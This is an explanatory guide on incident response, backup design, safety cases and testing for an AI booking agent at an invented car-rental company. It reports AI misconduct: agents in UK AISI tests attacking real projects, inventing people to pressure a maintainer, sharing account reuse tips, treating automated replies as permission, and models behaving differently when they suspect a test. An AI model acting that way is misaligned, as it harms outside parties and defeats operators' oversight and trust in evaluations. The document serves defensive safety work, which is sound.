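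The guidance covers "control incidents", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, either on the task or to keep people in oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is one that targets an information system. The two can overlap, but an agent can also cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders.

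A footnote excludes actions caused by an attacker's text (prompt injection) or a deliberately planted flaw in the model. The agencies count these actions as instructed and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The deletion at PocketOS would therefore qualify, but not if a hostile email had caused it. Parnes objects that this leaves deployers and victims with a blind spot.

The exclusion makes sense for classifying incidents, because a company has to look for an attacker after a prompt injection but examine the agent if it acted on its own. But nobody knows the cause in the first hour, so the exclusion shouldn't affect the first steps. The definition would also probably not cover an agent that enters a wrong return date, even if the booking is lost, because the agent may not have broken any limit. The booking company should therefore use harm to bookings as its own trigger,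 whatever the cause.

### SP 800-61r3 and the Coalition for Secure AI

The ten practices build on SP 800-61r3, NIST's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. The guide organises the work by the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. An organisation prepares by governing its risks, identifying what it has and protecting it. It then detects incidents, responds to them and recovers, and uses what it learns to improve its preparations. Because the guide is not specific to AI, it is useful for the non-AI parts of the booking company's system, such as the database and the cloud account.

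The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, uses the same functions in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) and adds actions for AI systems to each. Under "respond", for instance, it suggests restoring a safe earlier version, slowing access and revoking leaked keys. The framework deals largely with attackers who exploit AI systems, so it covers prompt injection, which the US agencies exclude. It is less suited to an agent that acts without instruction. The closest entry in its summary of incident types is "Unexpected/Harmful Outputs", which doesn't fully describe an action such as deleting a database.

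The coalition's most practical addition is a table of roles. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, legal and compliance staff are consulted, and communications staff are informed. The coalition tells readers to adapt the table, and the booking company should. If the on-call lead has to consult a lawyer before stopping the agent at 3 a.m., that consultation will take longer than any other step.

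The two documents work best together for the booking company, because SP 800-61r3 supplies the overall process and the coalition's framework lists AI problems to prepare for. NIST plans to update its guide to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The first part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

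Plans of this kind seem to be good value. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among measures to improve AI security, but did not include them in the ten most important measures. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

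None of this guidance helps much with restoring customers' bookings. The recovery stage in the US practices is about containing the agent, and recovery in the coalition's summary is mostly retraining or patching the model, cleaning data and replacing keys.

### Choosing what to restore from

Restoring a table from an hourly snapshot loses half an hour of bookings on average. If the agent empties the booking table at 2:50 and the last snapshot is from 2:00, restoring it loses 50 minutes of bookings, which staff then have to rebuild.

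Many databases write each change to a log before they apply it. In a point-in-time restore, engineers restore an older full copy and replay the logged changes up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the bad write. This loses almost nothing from before the damage, but it also discards every change after it. If staff notice the problem six hours later, the restore erases the bookings customers made in those six hours. The infrastructure engineer should therefore restore into a separate database and copy back only the damaged records.

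Old copies help only if the company still has one from before the error. Suppose the company takes a snapshot every hour and keeps each for 24 hours. The agent corrupts some bookings at noon on Monday, and staff notice at 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The oldest snapshot is then from 6 p.m. on Monday, six hours after the damage, so every snapshot contains the error.

To avoid this, the company has to keep snapshots for at least

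R = D + I + H

where D is the longest time an error may go unnoticed, I is the interval between snapshots, and H is the time staff need to suspend the deletion of old ones. In the example that is 30 + 1 + 1, or 32 hours. But the wrong return dates that nobody notices for three weeks would require more than 21 days. Keeping every hourly snapshot for a year would mean 8,760 copies. The company could instead keep hourly snapshots for two days, daily ones for 90 days and monthly ones for a year, which comes to about 150. The price is precision, since the last clean daily copy may be almost a day older than the error.

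If only a few changes are wrong, the agent's log may be better than any snapshot for restoring the old values. The agent makes about ten production writes in 30 hours, and the log holds the value before each one, so staff can reverse them by hand. They first have to check that nobody has edited the booking since, or they may overwrite a later change by the customer. This method fails if a command has emptied a whole table, because the log may then contain the command without the rows.

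Soft deletion, such as the 48-hour delay Railway introduced, is the quickest remedy, but it protects only against deletions, not against wrong values.

### Why backups need a different credential

Backups are at risk if the agent's credential can delete them. The deletions at PocketOS and on Alexey Grigorev's websites both destroyed the nearest backups along with the data. A thief with such a credential could do the same deliberately. If the claim that data can be restored depends on copies the agent's credential can reach, one fault defeats both prevention and recovery.

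The booking company can separate them as follows:

1. A backup service in another account connects to the database with a credential that permits only reading, and makes a copy.
2. The backup account accepts no commands from the agent, the broker or the database administrator.
3. Nobody can delete a copy before its set date, and changing that date requires two people.
4. The person who restores data has a credential that can read backups and write to a new, empty database, so a mistake can't overwrite the live one.

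Having the backup service fetch the data is safer than having the database server send it. A server that sends backups has to hold a credential for the backup account, and an intruder on the server could use that credential to overwrite old copies. The company must also keep the key that decrypts its backups outside the main account. Otherwise, losing the account could make the surviving copies unreadable.

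### Effects that nobody can undo

A restored database contains the right bookings, but it has no effect on what has already left the company. For these effects staff need compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the harm:

- Payments: staff can refund a wrong charge, but the customer may have missed another payment in the meantime.
- Messages: staff can send a correction, but a customer who believed a false cancellation notice may already have booked elsewhere.
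- Disclosed data: staff can ask the recipient to delete a customer list and can replace any passwords in it, but they can't check that no copy remains.

Compensating actions can go wrong too. If the connection fails during a refund and staff try again, the customer may receive the money twice. If each refund has a unique number, the payment system can recognise the second attempt. A person should approve compensating actions, because the agent that caused the problem may still have the wrong facts.

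Restoring data can also cause new effects outside the system. If a customer pays an hour after the company makes a backup, the restored data will still list her payment as due, and an automatic job may charge her again. Engineers should keep payments and emails switched off until they have compared the restored bookings with the payment provider's records.

Some developers say their software can undo an agent's work, usually by saving the state before each step. Such software can reverse only the changes it has recorded, in systems it controls. Before relying on it, the company should have the agent change a booking, send an email and start a job in another system, then use the undo function and check which changes remain. Past incidents are of little use for estimating recovery time, because PocketOS and Grigorev both relied on their providers for copies or tools they didn't have themselves.

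### Deciding whether to restart

The agencies advise organisations to resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the leaders should first hear what the risks are. At the booking company this decision belongs to the managing director, who also accepted the original risk. The director could require that:

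- staff can explain which safeguards failed, or have removed the permission involved;
- the repaired system blocks a replay of the same incident;
- every old credential fails when an engineer tries it;
- the monitors, the logs and the stop command all pass a new test;
- the restored bookings match the payment records;
- the safety case lists the failure, and a new restore test supports the changed claim.

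A replay is a minimum requirement, as it tests the new controls only against an incident that everyone now understands.

Operators can restart an agent in stages. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research jobs in which models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and judged each job individually before letting it resume. Many jobs were still paused in mid-August, according to Help Net Security. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks at two independent layers before resuming. The booking agent could similarly spend a week with read access, then a week making only the less sensitive writes, before it gets production credentials again.

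### A drill that produces evidence

A discussion around a table can reveal that nobody knows who may stop the agent, but it can't establish how long stopping takes. For that the company needs a drill on a copy of its production system, with the same permissions and backup arrangements. Someone outside the response team runs it:

1. Thirty hours before the drill, the organiser uses the test agent's access to change the return dates of 20 invented bookings.
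2. The organiser also schedules a job for later that night, starts a second agent and leaves a database connection open.
3. At an unannounced time, the organiser phones the on-call lead as a customer whose booking is wrong.
4. The on-call lead follows the written plan while the organiser records the time of each step.
5. After the lead reports that the agent has stopped, the organiser tries the old tokens and the open connection, and waits to see whether the scheduled job runs.
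6. The infrastructure engineer restores the bookings without using the database administrator's account, as if an intruder had taken it over.
7. The organiser compares the result with a private list of what every booking should contain, including some that invented customers made after the damage.

The record should state what failed as plainly as what worked. Results from an invented drill might look like this:

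| Measure | Limit | Result | Change to the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | Evidence for claim 3.2 |
| Time until no old credential works | 5 minutes | 41 minutes, through the open connection | New defeater; the stop command must close connections |
| Scheduled jobs that ran afterwards | 0 | 1 | New defeater; the stop command must pause the scheduler |
| Damaged bookings restored | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Evidence for claim 3.3 |
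| Good new bookings lost | 0 | 3 | Claim 3.3 fails until the engineer restores into a separate database |
| Time to restore | 8 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | Evidence for claim 3.3 |

The organiser keeps the timings, logs and list of bookings so that an assessor can check the comparison independently. Staff then correct the three failures and repeat the drill, because the revised plan is not evidence until they have tried it.

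## Testing the claims and keeping the case up to date

A successful drill shows that staff can restore damaged bookings, but not how often the agent will damage them. The invented car-rental company's safety case makes several kinds of claim, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Claim it suits | Example at the invented company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | The agent cannot do something | An engineer tries to delete a decoy table with the agent's credentials | Someone may change the permission the next day |
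| Adversarial test | A safeguard blocks harmful actions | Engineers send the approval gate wrong and malicious changes | An attacker may think of something the engineers didn't |
| Staged deployment | The agent seldom goes wrong in ordinary work | The agent proposes changes while clerks make the real ones | Rare errors may not appear for years |
| Recovery drill | Staff can repair damage in time | Staff restore 20 damaged bookings | The organiser chooses the damage |
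| Field record | The whole system performs as the case predicts | Staff count a year's harmful writes, including the blocked ones | Nobody counts an error that nobody noticed |

A few attempts are enough to check a configuration, but claims about a model's behaviour need many trials and statistical analysis, because the model may give different outputs for the same request.

Testers also have to decide how much the model should find out for itself. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) examined whether four frontier models looked for signs of danger before they acted. The models that looked most often were not always the ones that stopped most often after seeing a warning. A test that puts the warning in the prompt therefore measures whether the agent stops when warned, but not whether it looks for warnings. If a note on a customer's account forbids changes by email,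 the booking company should leave the note in the account during the test and see whether the agent checks for it.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes n writes without an unrecoverable loss. If each write has the same chance p of causing one, and the writes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

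(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives np ≈ 3, so p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A three-month trial of the booking agent would cover about 720 production writes. Even if none of them caused a loss, the true loss rate could still be as high as 1 in 240, about 120 times what the owner tolerates. To demonstrate the target of one loss in 29,200 writes directly, the company would need 3 × 29,200, or 87,600, production writes without a loss, which would take 30 years at 8 a day. A single loss during that time would raise the requirement to about 138,500 writes.

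Simulation can produce enough trials quickly, but the rule assumes that they are independent and resemble real work. If each simulated write took a minute, 20 copies of the agent could finish 87,600 of them in about three days. But if the company generated them all by rewording 100 customer emails, it would have something closer to 100 trials. A simulation also can't easily include the clerk who notices a wrong date three weeks later, and whether a loss can be recovered depends partly on whether anyone notices the error.

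### Combining layers

The company can test each layer separately and multiply the failure rates. Suppose that the agent attempts a harmful write once in every 500 production writes, the approval gate misses 1 in 20 of those, and staff fail to repair 1 in 10 of the ones that get through. If the layers fail independently, the loss rate is

1/500 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

This is well below the target of about 3.4 in 100,000 and amounts to about 0.3 losses in ten years. By the rule of three, the company could support the three figures with 1,590 trials instead of 87,600: 1,500 clean proposals from the agent, 60 harmful requests that the gate blocks and 30 successful repairs.

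In practice, the company would need to test more than 60 harmful requests. A gate that misses 1 in 20 has only about a 5% chance of blocking 60 in a row, so the gate must be better than the company claims to be likely to pass. A longer test can allow some misses. For example, four misses in 200 harmful requests support an upper bound of just under 5% on the miss rate.

The multiplication is where such an argument is most likely to go wrong. Suppose the gate checks each new return date against the company's stored copy of the customer's email, and the clerks who look for errors the next day use the same copy. If the software that imports emails garbles a date, the gate approves the wrong change and the clerks confirm it. This is a common-cause failure. If it defeats both the gate and recovery in 5% of harmful attempts, the loss rate becomes

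1/500 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/20 × 1/10) ≈ 11/100,000

The company would then expect about three losses in ten years, over three times the target. The shared fault accounts for 10 of the 11, so a better gate would hardly help. Giving the clerks the original emails would help more.

The company can also test the gate and recovery together by following each harmful write through both and counting how often both fail. To meet the target, they must fail together in no more than 1.7% of attempts, whatever the reason. About 175 joint trials without such a failure would support that figure, and the company would no longer have to assume that the two fail independently. The trials must include the real email import, because a test that starts with clean data would miss this fault.

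Multiplying the bounds also lowers the statistical confidence. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could reach 15%. The company can therefore claim only 85% confidence that all three hold. The product may still be below the target when one bound is wrong, since the others may be too cautious, but the company can't count on that. For 95% confidence overall, it can set each bound at about 98.3%. This changes the rule of three to roughly a rule of 4.1 and raises the number of clean trials needed from 1,590 to about 2,170.

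This arithmetic doesn't work for a determined attacker. Ordinary customer emails may cause errors at a fairly steady rate, but someone who finds a message that fools the agent will send it again. For prompt injection, the company should assume that the harmful attempt will happen and rely on limits that still hold when the agent is fooled, such as letting an email change only its sender's bookings.

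### Staged deployment

The figure of 1 harmful attempt in 500 has to come from work like the agent's own. The company can collect the evidence in stages, each of which gives the agent a little more freedom:

1. Replay: the agent answers 3,000 past requests on a copy of the database, and staff compare its proposals with what the clerks did.
2. Shadow: the agent proposes a change for each new request, but a clerk makes the real change without seeing the proposal.
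3. Approval: the agent makes the change after a clerk approves it.
4. Limited autonomy: the agent works alone at one depot during the day.
5. Full use: the agent works alone everywhere, including overnight.

The statistical evidence comes mainly from replay, where one wrong proposal in 3,000 would support the 1-in-500 figure with 95% confidence. The shadow stage would need about six months of flawless proposals to do the same. It is used instead to test whether the replay was realistic, for instance whether customers have started making requests that don't appear in the old emails.

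During the approval stage, the company should count every proposal the clerk rejects as an error by the agent. Otherwise the record will show how well the agent and the clerk work together, even though the clerk will stop checking proposals in the next stage. The company should also decide in advance which results will move the agent to the next stage and which will return it to an earlier one. If it waits, a manager with a deadline can find a reason to discount the latest error.

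### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Outside testing can reveal behaviour that a company would not think to look for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

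AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. The challenge was hard, and errors in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve it without going beyond the intended task. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

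Ten in 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one, in 35 runs. The other five models had none in 44 runs. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent.

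AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. The model under test had a hacking task, a history of failed attempts and what looked like accidental internet access. Other language models simulated the internet, so the model could not reach any real systems. The cyber classifiers were again off.

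Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete out-of-scope attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. GPT-5.5 also faced fewer scenarios than the others.

AISI measured what agents do in these scenarios but not how often they would encounter them in deployment, so its results are not deployment rates. If one task in 10,000 resembled these scenarios, a 29.2% rate would mean about 3 attacks in 100,000 tasks, but nobody knows the real share for a booking agent, whose work involves no hacking. The rates are also per run, and a run could last 200 turns, so they can't be compared with a limit of 3.4 losses in 100,000 writes.

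Comparisons within the test are more useful. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The booking company should add such a sentence, but 4 in 49 is still too many to make it the only safeguard.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission. An agent that works overnight may well receive similar messages from its own harness. The company should make the automatic reply a refusal, and its policy service should accept approval only from a logged-in employee.

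OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round, with Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes launch figures in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but both findings may be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. A company choosing between models should therefore give more weight to a few hundred trials on its own task than to either ranking.

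### Models that recognise tests

A test of a model is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

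Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models in tasks that ranged from chat to controlling a robot. In hazardous tasks where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of the longer episodes in which it controlled the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion didn't reliably lead to caution. In one episode, a model poured something hazardous after reasoning that the evaluation probably required it to.

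Such comparisons can mislead, because the episodes that look like tests may also be the ones where the danger is obvious. Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, the effect on safety-relevant behaviour differed in size and direction from model to model. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. A transcript with no such remarks proves little, because a model may have learned about evaluations in training and behave more safely in them without mentioning it.

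Recognising a simulation can also make an agent's behaviour worse. Astra sometimes justified its attacks on the grounds that its targets were simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of its high attack rate, but they doubt that the stated reasons were always the real ones. In one case, Astra miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters and concluded from this that the code was fake.

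A model that takes risks when it thinks its environment isn't real is also dangerous in deployment, because it may mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The booking agent might make the same mistake if the name of a production database still contains the word "test".

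The company can make its own tests harder to recognise by using real emails with the names changed and the same tools and harness. This won't remove every clue. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators. A better check is to compare the agent's error rate in the replay stage with its rate in the shadow stage, where the requests are real. If the shadow rate is much higher, the replay results can't support the claim.

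The layered argument also leaves some room for error. As long as the gate and recovery perform as the company assumes and fail independently, harmful attempts could become about 3.4 times as frequent, rising from 1 in 500 to 1 in 146, before the loss rate exceeded the target. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was about 1.6 times as high when it didn't suspect a test, and an increase of that size would be well within the margin. That result comes from a robot task, which is a poor guide to booking errors, but a safety case is too fragile to accept if it fails when the model is slightly worse in real use than in tests.

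### What reopens the case

Test results apply to the system that the company tested. The safety case should therefore list the events that reopen it and the evidence each one makes doubtful:

- A new model: the old trials bound only the old model's error rate, so the company repeats the replay and shadow stages. It also retests the gate, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.
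- A new tool: engineers look for side effects, and for anything the agent can do by combining the tool with those it already has.
- A wider scope: the administrator measures the credential's permissions again, and the security lead revises the list of ways to lose bookings.
- A newly connected system: if a partner's website starts to read return dates, a wrong date can now cause harm that the company's snapshots can't repair.
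- A near miss: the last safeguard stopped a loss, or harmful attempts are more frequent than the case predicts.
- An expired assumption: something that was true when the author wrote it down may no longer be true.

Planned changes can wait until the tests are complete. If the company discovers a change that has already happened, such as a supplier's unannounced update, the conditions in the top claim no longer hold and the agent should stop writing.

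AISI's results show how much a new model can change the outcome of a test. In the same simulation, the rate of complete attacks rose from 0% to 6% to 29% across three OpenAI models. If a company had tested only the first model and then upgraded twice, its evidence, however strong, would have been about a model it no longer used.

The company can set a threshold for near misses in advance. At 1 harmful attempt in 500, it should expect about six a year. If the rate is that low, 11 or more in a year would happen only about 4% of the time, so the company should reopen the case at the eleventh, even if the gate blocked every attempt. Staff should also search older logs for earlier examples. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others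 as serious. That is reassuring, though a reviewer from the same model family as the agent may miss the same things.

Assumptions are the easiest items to forget, because they can stop being true without any visible event. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time.

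In a more recent example, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

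The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No defenders responded, the model's safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting point than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but it advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. If the booking company's safety case assumes that breaking in would take a skilled team several weeks, the security lead should revise it now, though the company needn't conclude that its backup account is open to intruders.

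Scheduling a review of every assumption, perhaps every six months, ensures that someone checks it even if nobody notices a trigger. Safety engineers have long complained about cases that nobody opens after approval. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 term for them, "safety case shelf-ware".

### Independent review, and how a case becomes advocacy

The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system to run, perhaps because there is a launch date or colleagues have spent a year on the project. Even an honest author starts to look for evidence that supports the conclusion and for reasons to set aside evidence that doesn't, and the safety case becomes one-sided.

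Repeated testing can make a gate look more reliable than it is. A gate that misses 1 in 20 harmful requests has about a 5% chance of blocking 60 in a row. If engineers make small, ineffective adjustments after each failed set and retest, they have about an even chance of getting at least one clean set within 15 attempts. The company can then truthfully cite 60 blocks out of 60 in its safety case, even though the gate has not improved. To prevent this, the company should record the number of trials and the result that would count as failure before testing begins, and report every set.

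An author can also narrow a claim to fit the evidence. Suppose a drill shows that staff can't rebuild bookings made through a partner's website. The author might redefine an unrecoverable loss to exclude those bookings, and the diagram would look as complete as before. A reviewer who reads only the latest version couldn't tell that the definition had changed, so the company should keep the earlier versions and record why each claim changed.

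Some critics doubt that the format can avoid the problem. Feakins and colleagues discuss Greenblatt's argument that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both have a point, because an author who begins the case before choosing the agent's permissions can still change the design if the evidence is bad, while one who begins a week before launch can do little except argue for the existing design.

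Independent review is the main remedy. Lee and colleagues envisage a validator, run by a government body or an accredited third party, that checks whether a case is complete and consistent, its evidence is authentic and the controls still work. After its own incident, AISI was arranging for METR to conduct a similar outside review.

A car-rental company may not find an accredited reviewer for an AI agent, but it could hire a security firm or exchange reviewers with another business. At a minimum, it should choose an employee who did not work on the agent and does not report to anyone who did. The reviewer needs the raw results, including the failed trials, and permission to run tests they choose. Reviewers who can only comment tend to focus on the safety case's wording, so the reviewer also needs the authority to delay the launch.

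An outside firm isn't automatically independent, because the company pays it and may choose another next year. The firm should therefore report to the managing director, who accepts the risk, and the company should set the fee before anyone knows the result.

The company could also ask for a written argument that the agent is unsafe. Some AI researchers have recommended that developers review such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. These objections seem to count more against relying on a risk case alone than against writing one, and the dissent that OpenAI's training guidelines require serves much the same purpose as a risk case. At the invented company, the reviewer could write two pages on how the agent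 is most likely to lose a booking, and the managing director would read them before signing.

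## Using existing security frameworks as evidence

An independent reviewer will probably ask which security frameworks the invented car-rental company follows. These control frameworks are organised lists of safeguards, called controls, such as a rule that every agent has its own identity. The author of a safety case can use a framework to find safeguards, or the hazards behind them, that nobody at the company had considered. It also gives the company and its reviewer a shared vocabulary. If staff already collect records for a security audit, they can reuse some of them as evidence.

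### What compliance can show

Compliance with a security framework shows that a control exists, but not how well it works. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* likewise treats planning controls and assessing their effectiveness as separate processes. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how well the control works and how much loss the owner tolerates, and no framework specifies that tolerance.

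Suppose a framework requires approval for risky writes, and two companies each meet the requirement by installing an approval gate. The first gate misses 1 in 20 harmful writes and the second misses half. With the booking agent's figures (1 harmful attempt in 500 production writes, and 1 failed repair in 10), the first company should expect about 0.3 unrecoverable losses in ten years and the second about three, which exceeds the owner's limit of one.

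### Turning a requirement into a claim

The most detailed government advice on securing agents is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five partner agencies co-wrote. It recommends verifying an agent's identity and authorisation at a central service for every request. In one hypothetical example, a customer-support agent relies on earlier permission decisions instead of having each new request checked, so it can still use sensitive account functions after an attacker takes over one of its components.

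The booking company could turn this recommendation into part of its safety case as follows:

1. Requirement: a central service checks the agent's identity and permissions for each request.
2. Claim: once staff withdraw a permission, no new production write that needs it succeeds.
3. Evidence that the control exists: the broker's settings, and a log with a policy decision for every write.
4. Evidence that it works: an engineer withdraws a test agent's permission between two writes, then tries the second write immediately, after one minute and after 14 minutes. The engineer repeats the test through a connection that was already open.
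5. Defeater: the broker may reuse recent decisions to save time. Answer: engineers turn this off for production writes.

An auditor who saw only the third item might record the requirement as met. But if the broker reused each access decision for 15 minutes, a faulty agent could make the rest of its 20 daily writes within that time, even after staff had withdrawn its permission.

This claim supports the company's broader claim that staff can stop the agent within a set time. It doesn't address wrong return dates, which the agent enters with a valid permission. The company should therefore record which hazard each control reduces. If a control doesn't reduce any listed hazard, either the company doesn't need it or the list is missing a hazard.

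### The six agencies' guidance

The guidance comes from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and from two US agencies, CISA and the NSA. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It consists of recommendations, mainly for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and divides the risks of agents into five groups. The agencies illustrate each group with an invented scenario:

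| Risk group | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario | Question for the booking company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool, then uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments | Could anyone reach the database through one of the agent's tools? |
| Design and configuration | Poor set-up lets access last too long or spread | The support agent relies on old decisions, and the attacker moves on to billing and refunds | Does any service still rely on a permission check from this morning? |
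| Behaviour | The agent acts unexpectedly, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks a software-update agent to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and it deletes them | Would the agent obey an extra request at the end of a customer's email? |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's false outputs | Could the agent that writes emails pass a wrong date back to the booking agent? |
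| Accountability | Nobody can trace an outcome to its cause | Several agents handle a payment or record wrongly, and scattered logs hide which one was at fault | Can staff trace one write through both agents? |

The groups overlap. The software-update agent could delete the logs only because it had permission to, so that scenario involves privilege as well as behaviour. The company therefore shouldn't divide its tolerated losses among the groups, although it could divide them among the four causes of incidents. The groups are more useful for checking whether the company's list of ways to lose bookings is complete.

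For example, the structural group includes attacks that exhaust a system's computing power. At the booking company, the broker waits for the policy service before each write, so an overload would delay customers' changes without destroying any bookings. The top claim covers only unrecoverable loss, so to cover this delay the company would need to add the second claim it has so far left out, about how long bookings may be unavailable.

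The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way of looking for danger in how the parts of a system, including its people, interact. They consider analysing each component separately insufficient. Anthropic's incident-response agent illustrates the problem, since it had narrow permissions but could ask another agent for a code change.

#### Advice on access

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, prove that identity before every privileged call, and receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. If an agent delegates work, the delegation should expire and leave a record.

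Most of this matches the booking company's design, except that the agencies also want organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that aren't on it. If the company's registry listed three copies of the booking agent and staff found four, they would have to find out who started the fourth.

The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The booking agent changes customers' records in a production database, so it probably falls outside that advice. In the same document, the agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some agents to attempt them. Even so, the company can't cite the guidance as support for the deployment as a whole. Its safety case should record where the deployment departs from the guidance and why, and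 the managing director should explicitly accept that departure.

#### Resilience before efficiency

Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The agencies' advice would settle some arguments at the booking company in advance. If the agent reaches its limit of 20 production writes on a busy bank holiday, a manager may want to lift the limit because customers are waiting. Under the advice, the company would keep the limit and have staff review the extra requests by hand. It would also keep the 48-hour delay on deletions, even if the list of duplicate bookings becomes a nuisance.

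The agencies also suggest considering other solutions, including removing a low-value process. If customers could change their return dates on a web page, the agent might not need to handle those requests. The web page would need its own checks, but a hidden instruction in an email could no longer change a date. An author who starts by asking "Is this agent safe enough?" could easily miss that option.

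### The UK's guidance and the ETSI standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, summarised the joint guidance in a May post, which the website New Business republished. The NCSC says that before organisations connect an agent to real systems, they should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The booking company's plan assigns people to restore data and restart the agent, but nobody to review the incident. The NCSC adds that the people responsible need the power and the incentive to intervene. For example, an on-call lead whose bonus depends on the agent's uptime would have a reason to hesitate before stopping it.

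For baseline requirements, the NCSC refers readers to EN 304 223, a European standard that the standards body ETSI published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*, it covers AI systems in general, with 13 principles spread over design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

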